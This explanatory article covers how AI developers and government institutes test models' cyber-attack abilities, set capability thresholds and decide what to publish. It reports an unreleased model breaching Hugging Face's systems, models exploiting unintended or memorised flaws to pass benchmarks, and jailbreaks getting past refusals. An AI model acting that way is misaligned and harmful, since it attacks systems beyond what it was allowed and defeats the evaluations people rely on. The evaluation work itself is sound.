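# How AI developers test models for cyber misuse and decide what to publish

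## What a cyber misuse evaluation is

A cyber misuse evaluation is a test of how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone attack computer systems. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run these tests before they release a model and use the results to help decide who may use it and under what restrictions. Most are capability evaluations, in which testers give the model a hacking task, usually with its protections against misuse switched off, and record how far it gets. Other tests measure how often the model refuses to help, or how much better people are at attacking a system with the model's help.

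### Basic security terms

Suppose a front-door lock sold to a hundred thousand households has a fault that lets a certain shape of tool open it without a key. In software, the fault is called a vulnerability, and the tool is an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the vulnerability. A vulnerability is a zero-day while the software's maker doesn't know about it and no fix exists. A patch is the fix the maker eventually releases, like a replacement part for the lock, and it protects only those who install it.

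That last condition explains much of the caution about publishing flaws. In *Common cyber attacks* (2016), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) separates bespoke attack tools, which require specialist knowledge to build, from commodity tools that anyone can find online. Zero-day exploits start out bespoke, and in 2016 a single undisclosed flaw could sell for hundreds of thousands of pounds. Once a flaw becomes known, reusable tools for exploiting it appear, sometimes within days, and people who could never have found the flaw themselves can attack any unpatched computer. Definitions vary slightly. The NCSC also counts user errors, such as leaving a default password unchanged, as vulnerabilities, and the American standards agency NIST includes hardware flaws in its glossary entry *zero day attack*.

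The NCSC divides an attack into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. The attacker studies the target, gets into a position to exploit a weakness, gains entry, and then carries out the attack's purpose, such as stealing documents or disrupting a business. AI researchers more often use a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which runs from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, applied this version at Google DeepMind to more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks. They argue that the main danger is AI making slow or expensive stages quick and cheap, so tests should target the stages that hold attackers up. They found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities, with much less coverage of reconnaissance, avoiding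 detection and keeping a foothold after entry, all areas where models showed promise. A model that scores poorly at writing exploits could therefore still be useful to an attacker.

### Helping a person and acting alone

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the other tools available. Rodriguez and colleagues describe two kinds of uplift: letting more people mount sophisticated attacks, and letting existing attackers work faster and on more targets. Autonomy is the model's ability to carry out an attack by itself. Uplift and autonomy require different experiments, and two studies from the research institute RAND show that the results can differ widely.

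The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the earlier study. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave three simulated attacks to 157 people of varying skill and let half of them use leading AI models of 2025. Most of the differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, the completion rate among novices was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and among technically trained participants it was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

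In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when processes hung.

Between the two studies, the models improved and an agent replaced the chatbot, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed to the jump. Still, there is good reason to think that the chatbot users' own skill partly limited their results. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes experts who wrote detailed, effective prompts and novices whose poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. A novice with a chatbot has to know what to ask and then carry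 out the answer, and an agent removes most of that burden. The model's autonomy therefore gives uplift to anyone who can install an agent, and a test of people using chatbots will understate what they could now do.

Autonomy also matters for scale, since an attack that needs no skilled operator can run against many targets at once. Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI defines its highest threshold in terms of serious attacks against well-defended systems "without human intervention".

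### Ability, willingness and safeguards

A model that can write an exploit may still refuse to do so. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters and monitoring that catch some of what the training misses. A new model can be more capable than the one before it and also refuse more often. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a company test containing 20 high-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI also tested both models on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. According to the company, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for cyber help, against 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, on prompts that OpenAI chose, and a real attacker can try again after a refusal.

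Capability tests usually run with safeguards off because a refusal scores the same as a failure. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of them needed three or more follow-up messages. The small uplift that Aguirre and colleagues measured therefore reflects both the capabilities of the 2025 models and their refusals.

A second reason is that safeguards are easier to lose than abilities. A new jailbreak may defeat them, and they offer little protection where a developer has released a model's weights (the files that make it run) for anyone to download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that malicious users of such a model can disable the outside filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. A developer deciding how strong its safeguards should be needs to know what the model can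 do without them.

Because the safeguards are switched off for the test, the score does not describe the product on sale. AISI included this warning with its most recent results, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The score is not an upper limit on the model's abilities either. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), mentions outside groups who reportedly got more out of some models than pre-release tests had, by improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A strong result is therefore firmer evidence than a weak one, because success proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, while failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right set-up.

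### Dual use

Almost everything these tests measure is dual use, meaning that it helps defenders as well as attackers. A company securing its software has to look for vulnerabilities, and often has to build an exploit to learn whether a flaw is serious. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA organised to improve software security. One AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, along with others nobody had intended. The same performance in a misuse evaluation would be a warning sign.

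Whether a higher score is bad news depends on whether attackers or defenders use the ability first, and on how quickly patches reach the people who need them. Zhang makes the pessimistic case that defenders must guard every way in while an attacker needs only one successful exploit, and that defenders cannot yet trust AI tools enough to put them in charge of important systems. But the owner of a program can search its source code before release, and Bengio and colleagues note that success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see it. That should favour the owners of closed software, though it doesn't help the many programs whose code is public. A test of attacking skill cannot show whether a higher score is bad news overall because, as Sperisen and colleagues observe, it leaves out what defenders gain from the same model.

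Dual use also complicates safeguards. A security engineer and a criminal may type the same request, so a filter that blocks the criminal also blocks the engineer. One response is to judge the user as well as the request. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can make the model more cautious about a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

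### From chatbot questions to real software

AISI began testing in November 2023, at first mostly by asking chatbots questions. It soon moved to capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver must retrieve hidden text from a deliberately vulnerable system. The models it tested completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models still failed most harder exercises. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, it solved 11, including only one of the 12 in the hardest group.

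A year later, such exercises were becoming too easy for the best models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports a 73% success rate for Anthropic's model on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. By then testers had turned to cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry an attack through many steps. That February, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI systems could not reliably sustain long attacks. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had solved a much harder range in every completed run. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the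 network. Some evaluators also test models on real systems. The security company Irregular now has models look for zero-days in real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" group.

Each move was a response to saturation, which occurs when the strongest models solve nearly everything in a test and their scores no longer show which is more capable. The replacement tests are closer to real attacks but more expensive to build and riskier to run.

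### Who takes part

Developers do much of the testing themselves and control access to unreleased models, so outsiders often depend on their cooperation. Fellows do some of the research. They receive funding and mentoring through fixed-term programmes and are not regular employees of the lab. Contracted evaluators such as Irregular contribute specialist skills and their own private tests. Government institutes such as AISI test models from several companies and can draw on expertise elsewhere in the state. AISI, for example, consulted the NCSC when building its newer ranges. Software maintainers, the companies and volunteers who look after a program, usually have no say in the testing but must write the patch when a model finds a flaw in their code.

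### Three kinds of finding

A lab may have three things to disclose: what its model can do, which software flaws the model found, and how real users misused it. A single test can produce more than one of these. During the OpenAI test that Fortune described, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. OpenAI could announce the score straight away, but it said it was disclosing the details of the two flaws to the maintainers.

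Attackers can't break into a computer with a published score, but they may use it to decide which model is worth trying to obtain. More detailed reports are more dangerous, especially if the testers explain how they got the best performance out of the model. If the testers also release the tasks, later models may be trained on them and score well from memory, so Rodriguez and colleagues used unpublished challenges. Zhang accepts that withholding methods can reduce the risk of spreading harmful information, but notes that it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the work or compare one lab's results with another's.

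Publishing a detailed description of a software flaw creates a direct danger that depends on timing. Before a patch exists, the description helps attackers against every user of the program. Afterwards, it helps them only against users who have not installed the patch, and it gives those users a reason to install it.

Reports of misuse draw on a company's monitoring of its users and describe attacks that people actually attempted. According to Bengio and colleagues, one developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. Such a report can warn likely victims and other AI companies, but it can also publicize a method that worked or show offenders how the company caught them. Incident reports are also weak evidence about AI's overall effect on cyber attacks because, as Bengio and colleagues caution, they rarely allow anyone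 to say with confidence whether AI or something else caused a trend.

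## Choosing threats and setting capability thresholds

Before testing a model, a developer has to decide which attacks it is worried about. It records these in a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want to attack, how much harm would follow, and where in the attack they would need help. The developer then sets its capability thresholds and publishes them in a policy called a frontier safety framework. If the threat model leaves out a kind of attack, the later tests probably won't cover it.

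### From an attacker to a test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how large developers choose which threats to test for. The forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company typically starts with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and studies past disasters such as the NotPetya malware of 2017. It writes scenarios that specify the attacker, the skills and tools they start with, the flaws they exploit and the damage they do. Then it looks for bottlenecks, the stages that defeat most attackers, and asks whether the model would get someone past them.

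*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of Meta's scenarios, in which an attacker wants to steal a company's most valuable secrets or hold it to ransom. The company has installed every patch and follows the best security practice. Meta is concerned about a model that could automate the entire attack in a short time, or for much less than criminals charge for the service. Such a model would have to enter the network, find the sensitive data, gain higher permissions and move from machine to machine, so Meta watches for the ability to run cyber operations autonomously. It treats a model as showing this ability if the model reliably completes complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. This is the weakest step in the reasoning, because the challenges specify exactly what to find, and real attackers work under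 much more uncertainty.

Developers also choose which attackers to consider, and most frameworks concentrate on people with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the frameworks generally contain little about state-backed groups, which may gain less from a model but could do the most harm. Microsoft's framework is a partial exception, since its top level also covers a well-resourced expert who uses a model to attack systems with strong defences.

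Developers also disagree about how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The AI company xAI sets its bar for catastrophic misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A ransomware attack that closed several hospitals for a week would probably fall below OpenAI's line. OpenAI says its wider safety measures cover many such lesser harms, but these harms don't determine its thresholds.

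### The thresholds side by side

A developer could base its threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. It could also use the estimated risk of harm, which is what people care about but is very hard to calculate. Most developers use capability as a compromise, although Meta starts from outcomes, as in the scenario above.

The table gives three developers' cyber thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, and it was still applying the Critical conditions in September 2026. The Google DeepMind and Anthropic thresholds are those in force in January 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum compiled its members' thresholds.

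| Developer and level | Ability that crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Examples are automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automating both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". |
| OpenAI, Critical, first condition | A model with tools finds zero-days and builds working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervention. |
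| OpenAI, Critical, second condition | Given only a high-level goal, the model devises and carries out complete, novel attack strategies against hardened targets. |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | The model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
| Anthropic, Cyber operations | The model can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Examples include finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. |

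Either condition makes a model Critical. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development and commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's wording emphasizes automation, whereas Anthropic's also covers a model that makes human attackers much more effective. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, objects that AI might help human attackers enormously before it automates anything. OpenAI's text is a little more flexible than this objection suggests, because it presents automation as one way of removing bottlenecks. A model that doubled a criminal gang's output but needed constant human supervision might therefore count as High if OpenAI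 chose to read its threshold that way. The same post called the Critical threshold extremely high, but less than seventeen months after publishing that threshold, OpenAI decided that a model had met it.

The wording may soon change. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document on its duties under California and EU law. That document covers cyber offence, but OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

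### Developers without a formal threshold

Jackson and colleagues list no risk level for Anthropic's entry, although it looks like a threshold. In its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into tiers and considers how novel, persistent and automated they are, but does not explicitly tie the tiers to thresholds.

Other developers had done less when Jackson and colleagues surveyed them for their January 2026 paper. xAI relied on what it called a "basic refusal policy" for cyber misuse and planned to publish thresholds later. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not specified thresholds, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no framework. A refusal policy may stop some misuse, but it gives a developer no reason to find out what its model could do if the refusals failed.

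That question is most pressing for developers of open-weight models, who cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Reflection AI, one such developer, judges its models by comparison with others. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers two dangers: a severe attack on critical infrastructure, and a general shift in advantage from defenders to attackers. The company rates a model "Limited" if, relative to comparable open-weight models, it does not materially shift that balance or expand the threats. It rates a model "Critical" if the model contributes decisively to either danger in a way that would have been impossible with an open model already released or with a frontier model lacking robust safeguards.

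Reflection AI gave Beam a rating of Limited. The company cited Beam's similar performance to comparable open models on hacking challenges, its small advantage over existing tools, and the benefits of open release to defenders.

### Why cyber thresholds are hard to set

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges weaknesses in its members' thresholds. Software makers patch old flaws while researchers find new ones, so an ability that looks advanced today may soon be part of routine defence. Companies also have no shared definition of "significant" uplift or "state of the art" security. They haven't settled how to weigh a little uplift for thousands of novices against uplift that helps a single attacker cause an enormous disaster.

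Even with agreed definitions, a company would still have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. The forum recommends combining several tests, since one result will rarely be enough. It also recommends asking whether the model is significantly better than other available resources at planning attacks, finding zero-days, developing complex malware, gaining higher permissions inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. But it gives no rule for how many of these five capabilities must improve, or by how much, for a model to cross the threshold. Two companies could follow the advice carefully, get the same results and classify their models differently. These admissions deserve some weight because they come from the companies' own trade body.

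### Measuring what a model makes cheaper

Developers can make "significant" more concrete by estimating how much cheaper a model makes an attack. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. They chose seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, based on how common and damaging they are and how much AI seemed likely to help.

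The tester then divides each attack into stages and estimates how much time, labour and expertise a human attacker needs for each one, and how hard it is to repeat against more targets. The tests concentrate on the most demanding stages. Each test compares the model, or a person using it, with a baseline such as a person using ordinary tools. The measurements include how long the stage takes, how often it succeeds and how much expertise it still requires. Finally, the tester combines the savings into a "cost differential score", perhaps giving more weight to the most common or most critical attacks.

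Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, including 80 to find a flaw and two to write a phishing email. A model that halves the search cuts the total time by 40%, even if it writes poor emails, whereas one that writes the email instantly cuts it by only 2%.

The method gives a developer a good reason to test one ability before another, but it is hard to carry out. When Rodriguez and colleagues tried their challenges on a Gemini model, they scored the percentage of successful attempts at each level of difficulty, which does not directly measure how much time or money an attacker would save. A combined score could also hide a steep drop in the cost of one rare but devastating attack. Someone must also decide how large a saving is too large. The AI developer Magic's threshold includes cutting an expert attacker's costs for finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by at least a factor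 of ten.

### Turning test scores into probabilities

Attacks can become cheaper without causing more harm, because defenders may improve at the same time. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, want developers to estimate the likelihood of harm directly. They object that current thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs, so a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as risky, no matter how uncertain the test results are. They also think companies focus too much on spectacular new attacks and could overlook gradual improvements in ordinary ones.

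One proposal is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as the quality of a model's phishing messages, and each arrow shows that one thing influences another. Test results, incident records and expert opinion supply the starting probabilities. When new evidence changes one probability, the software recalculates the rest.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose tests suggest a 60% chance that a model writes phishing messages as well as an expert does. If it does, a campaign using it succeeds 20% of the time, and if it doesn't, 5% of the time. The overall chance of success is (0.6 × 0.20) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.14, or 14%. If a new test raises the 60% to 90%, the overall chance rises to 18.5%. If better email filters instead cut the 20% to 10%, the overall chance falls from 14% to 8%, but a capability score would not change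 because the model is as capable as before. Analysts can also work backwards from a harm to its most likely causes, or vary one number at a time to see which affects the result most.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing but do not offer a finished threshold. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and the industry reports that would supply many of the numbers may exaggerate threats to create demand. There is also no set of past catastrophes to check the estimates against. The researchers argue that probability ranges avoid the false precision of a single score, but a range based on an expert's guess can look as authoritative as one from a careful experiment. More dependably, the approach lets people who disagree about a model find out which number they disagree about. They would still have to agree on how much risk is tolerable, which Jackson and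 colleagues regard as a question for society rather than for statisticians.

### How much room the words leave

For now, developers classify their models against thresholds written in words, which they have to interpret. OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't define "many" systems or what makes a system "hardened". When OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the expert-led tests it described covered a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A model that can break both can probably break many other systems, so the classification is reasonable. But a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued from the same results that two systems are not "many". OpenAI's summary also described the model as working "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than the framework's "without human intervention".

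OpenAI responds to this uncertainty by acting before it is sure. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company was already planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. This caution makes vague wording less dangerous, but only as long as the company chooses to remain cautious. Under the OpenAI framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

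Numerical thresholds would leave less room for interpretation. OpenAI's 2023 draft included one, suggesting that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues could not determine why. The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds because they are easier to measure than risk and more informative than computing power. It accepts that developers must still use judgement and that an agreed meaning of "significant" would help.

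### What attackers already have

A threshold based on ability alone can require strict safeguards for a model that is no more useful to criminals than one they can already download. The safeguards then deny defenders access but barely hinder attackers. Reflection AI's relative standard avoids this problem, but it lets the limit rise as stronger models are released. If a rival releases a much stronger open model, Reflection AI can match it and still rate its own model Limited, and the next company can then compare its model with both. A closed developer that releases a powerful model with weak safeguards also makes it harder for any later open model to count as Critical. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually normalise intolerable risks, and they favour comparisons with people or with tools that don't use AI.

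OpenAI tracks a kind of risk only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that attackers could not cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons also uses the 2021 baseline, but its cyber thresholds have no stated baseline. OpenAI's framework covers marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what is already possible, in a later part on safeguards. Amazon includes a baseline in the threshold itself, counting only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

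A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what the release would add, which it can learn by comparing the model with last month's open models. Comparing the model with the tools of 2021 shows how far AI has changed what attackers can do in total. A developer that makes only the first comparison could approve a long series of releases that each add very little, without noticing their combined effect.

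## Testing single skills with hacking challenges and exploit benchmarks

Developers need measurements to compare with their chosen baseline, and the easiest to collect come from testing one skill at a time. The model gets one contained problem, such as breaking into a program, and software checks whether it succeeded. Testers can run hundreds of these problems in parallel and repeat them on each new model.

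### How a challenge works

To build a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester sets up a vulnerable program or server in an isolated environment and hides a piece of text, the flag, where ordinary users can't read it. The model receives written instructions, a scaffold and a limit on time, actions or tokens (the word fragments models read and write). It passes if it submits the flag before reaching the limit.

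The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its challenges into four tiers, called technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the suite has 95 tasks covering skills such as breaking codes, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI gives each recent model five attempts at each task and reports the average success rate. Models may use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier tiers and up to 50 million on the two harder ones.

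Claude Mythos Preview scored 73% on the expert tier in April 2026. By the end of that month, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4%, and now reported 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%. Mythos Preview's score had changed by more than the gap between it and GPT-5.5, so the order of the top two means little. Their lead over the other two models is more convincing. AISI's newest cyber results, from December, come from a simulated network instead of these challenges.

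### One attempt or many

Testers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A large k can make a weak model look strong. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, its chance of failing a task 16 times in a row is 0.9^16, or about 19%, so its pass@16 is about 81%.

This calculation works only if every attempt has the same chance of success. Some tasks tend to be easy for a real model and others impossible, so extra attempts help much less. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives an example from SRE-Bench, a test of analysing programs without their source code. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. If it had a 55.9% chance on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, but it solved 68.7%. Converting reliably between pass@1 and pass@4 scores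 requires the results for each task.

The relevant number depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who can practise on a private copy of the software can fail fifteen times and lose only computing time, so pass@16 is a fair measure of the danger. Against a live system, a failed attempt may crash the program or alert its owner. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, note that an attacker may get only one try, which is why buyers of exploits value reliability.

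### From a crash to a working exploit

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated two older benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, by the spring of 2026. Cybench consists of 40 professional-level challenges from four hacking competitions. CyberGym uses 1,507 vulnerabilities from real software. For each one, the model reads a description of the flaw and must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one.

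Faults in CyberGym can make it stop being informative at 85%, well short of a perfect score. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make clear that a crash caused by a different flaw earns nothing, and leading models can crash the program more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* lists 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Differences of two points near the top may reflect how models read the instructions.

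CyberGym also tests only whether a model can crash a program. A crash proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually wants to make the program run code of their choosing, which is much harder. In May 2026, two academic groups published benchmarks for this harder step, using flaws that the software's makers had already fixed.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41, all in the V8 browser engine | 898: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel |
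| Main clue for the model | The code change that fixed the flaw | An input that triggers the flaw |
| Standard defences | On | Off in the main test |
| Limit per attempt | 300 rounds of thinking and action | Two hours |
| Attempts | Best of three | One |
| Credit | 16 separate capabilities | Pass or fail |
| Who checks | Software alone | Software, then an AI judge |

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) targets V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Billions of devices use V8, and Lee and Brumley chose it because its makers have defended it unusually well. One defence is a sandbox, which walls off the memory a web page can use so that a flaw in V8 does not immediately give an attacker access to the rest of the program.

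One benchmark divides the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 capabilities, arranged in five tiers. A model must first reach the faulty code, then trigger the flaw, then gain some control over memory inside the sandbox. Next it must reach memory outside the sandbox, and finally take over what the program does. The highest capability is full code execution, which in a browser is like controlling an entire tab.

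Grading software checks each capability with a small test. To prove that it can read protected memory, for example, the model's program must return a random number that the grader has just put there. The grader repeats the check with new numbers and a new memory layout, so an answer copied from a website fails. In one set of runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit.

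All nine models in the study reached the faulty code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. The eight publicly available models mostly got no further than the sandbox. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws and Opus 4.7 on 12, but neither escaped it in the main test. GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own Codex tool. Mythos Preview achieved it on 18. Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the scaffold reminded models to keep working or to wrap up, and Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 16 flaws in that version. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, combined both versions and reported 21 of 41.

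Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's authors verified the results and transcripts. Pass-or-fail scoring would have given seven of the public models zero, hiding the difference between one that could barely trigger a flaw and one that had reached the sandbox boundary.

The benchmark still leaves out much of an attack. The model is given the patch, so its score is most relevant to attacks on people who have not yet installed it. The model also knows which version it is attacking, and it does not have to do anything useful after taking control. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as success rates for real attacks.

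### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each task gives the model an input that triggers a flaw. The model has to develop that input into an exploit that runs code without permission and retrieves a flag.

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. The other three models each succeeded on 12 or fewer. But GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on kernel flaws, succeeding on 22 compared with 12. Wang and colleagues regard the kernel tasks as an especially strong sign of advanced skill.

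The model's 157 successes are 17% of all 898 tasks. However, some of the flaws probably cannot give any attacker control. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI privately that they thought 60–70% could. If 65% is right, only about 584 tasks have a solution, and the model solved about 27% of them. Using 60% or 70% instead gives 29% or 25%. The 17% figure is correct, but a reader who sees it will probably assume that a better hacker could have done many of the tasks the model failed, when about a third of all the tasks may be impossible.

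Capturing a flag did not always mean that the model had exploited the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but in 69 of those tasks it used a different flaw. GPT-5.5 did the same in 90 of its 210. In some cases the model found a more useful flaw nearby, and in rarer ones it abandoned the assigned flaw as hopeless and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues therefore had an AI judge review the record of each success to check whether the model had used the intended route.

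Of two possible judges, the one based on GPT-5.5 agreed with human experts on all 58 cases they had labelled. The one based on Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly gave credit for an unintended route in the other two. Only the Opus judge assessed Mythos Preview, so that model's score of 157 may be slightly too high.

The better number for comparing models at the same job is still 157, but it is reasonable to look at 226 as well when judging misuse, since a criminal does not care which flaw gives access. Some of the 69 extra successes may have come from flaws the model remembered from old versions of the software, but real computers run old versions too.

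Standard defences affect the scores more than either correction. When Wang and colleagues switched them on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. A headline score with the defences off is therefore better evidence of a model's skill than of the danger it poses to a well-maintained computer.

### Astra's perfect score

ExploitBench remained a useful test of the strongest models for less than four months. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators used it to compare the Chinese model Kimi K3 with others (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort the company tested. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%.

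OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each of the 41 flaws and awarded full marks if any attempt achieved full code execution, so a score of 100% means that Astra fully exploited every flaw at least once. The nearest equivalent for Mythos Preview in May is 21 of 41, from six attempts at each flaw.

The results may also reflect contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a test's answers, or similar material, during training. The 41 flaws were public, and people had written about how to exploit them. OpenAI acknowledges that the results "may be artificially inflated" for this reason. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to achieve full code execution.

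This case shows a weakness in the benchmark's design. The random numbers stop a model from copying an old answer, but checking them shows only what an attack achieved, not which flaw made it possible. Lee and Brumley had presented automatic grading as an advantage over ExploitGym's AI judge because software gives the same verdict every time, but an AI judge might have noticed the substitution.

To find out what Astra could do without help from memory, OpenAI built its test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Astra's score shows that it can exploit flaws it could not have read about. Its drop from 100% to 39% can't be attributed entirely to memory, because the new test also includes official releases of Chrome, and some of the flaws may not permit code execution.

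Other tests are wearing out too. OpenAI has retired its own collection of capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because its models had saturated them. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, which appears to leave plenty of room. If only 65% of the tasks have a solution, though, Astra has already solved about two-thirds of those that do. (OpenAI used an updated version with 869 tasks and removed the time limit, so this score is not directly comparable with the 17% from May.)

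Saturation is a problem for a company with capability thresholds because the test stops measuring further gains just as the model nears a threshold. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's abilities exceed what the test requires. OpenAI did not rely on ExploitBench alone when it classified Astra as Critical, and the decision would have been hard to defend if it had.

### Scores that are too low

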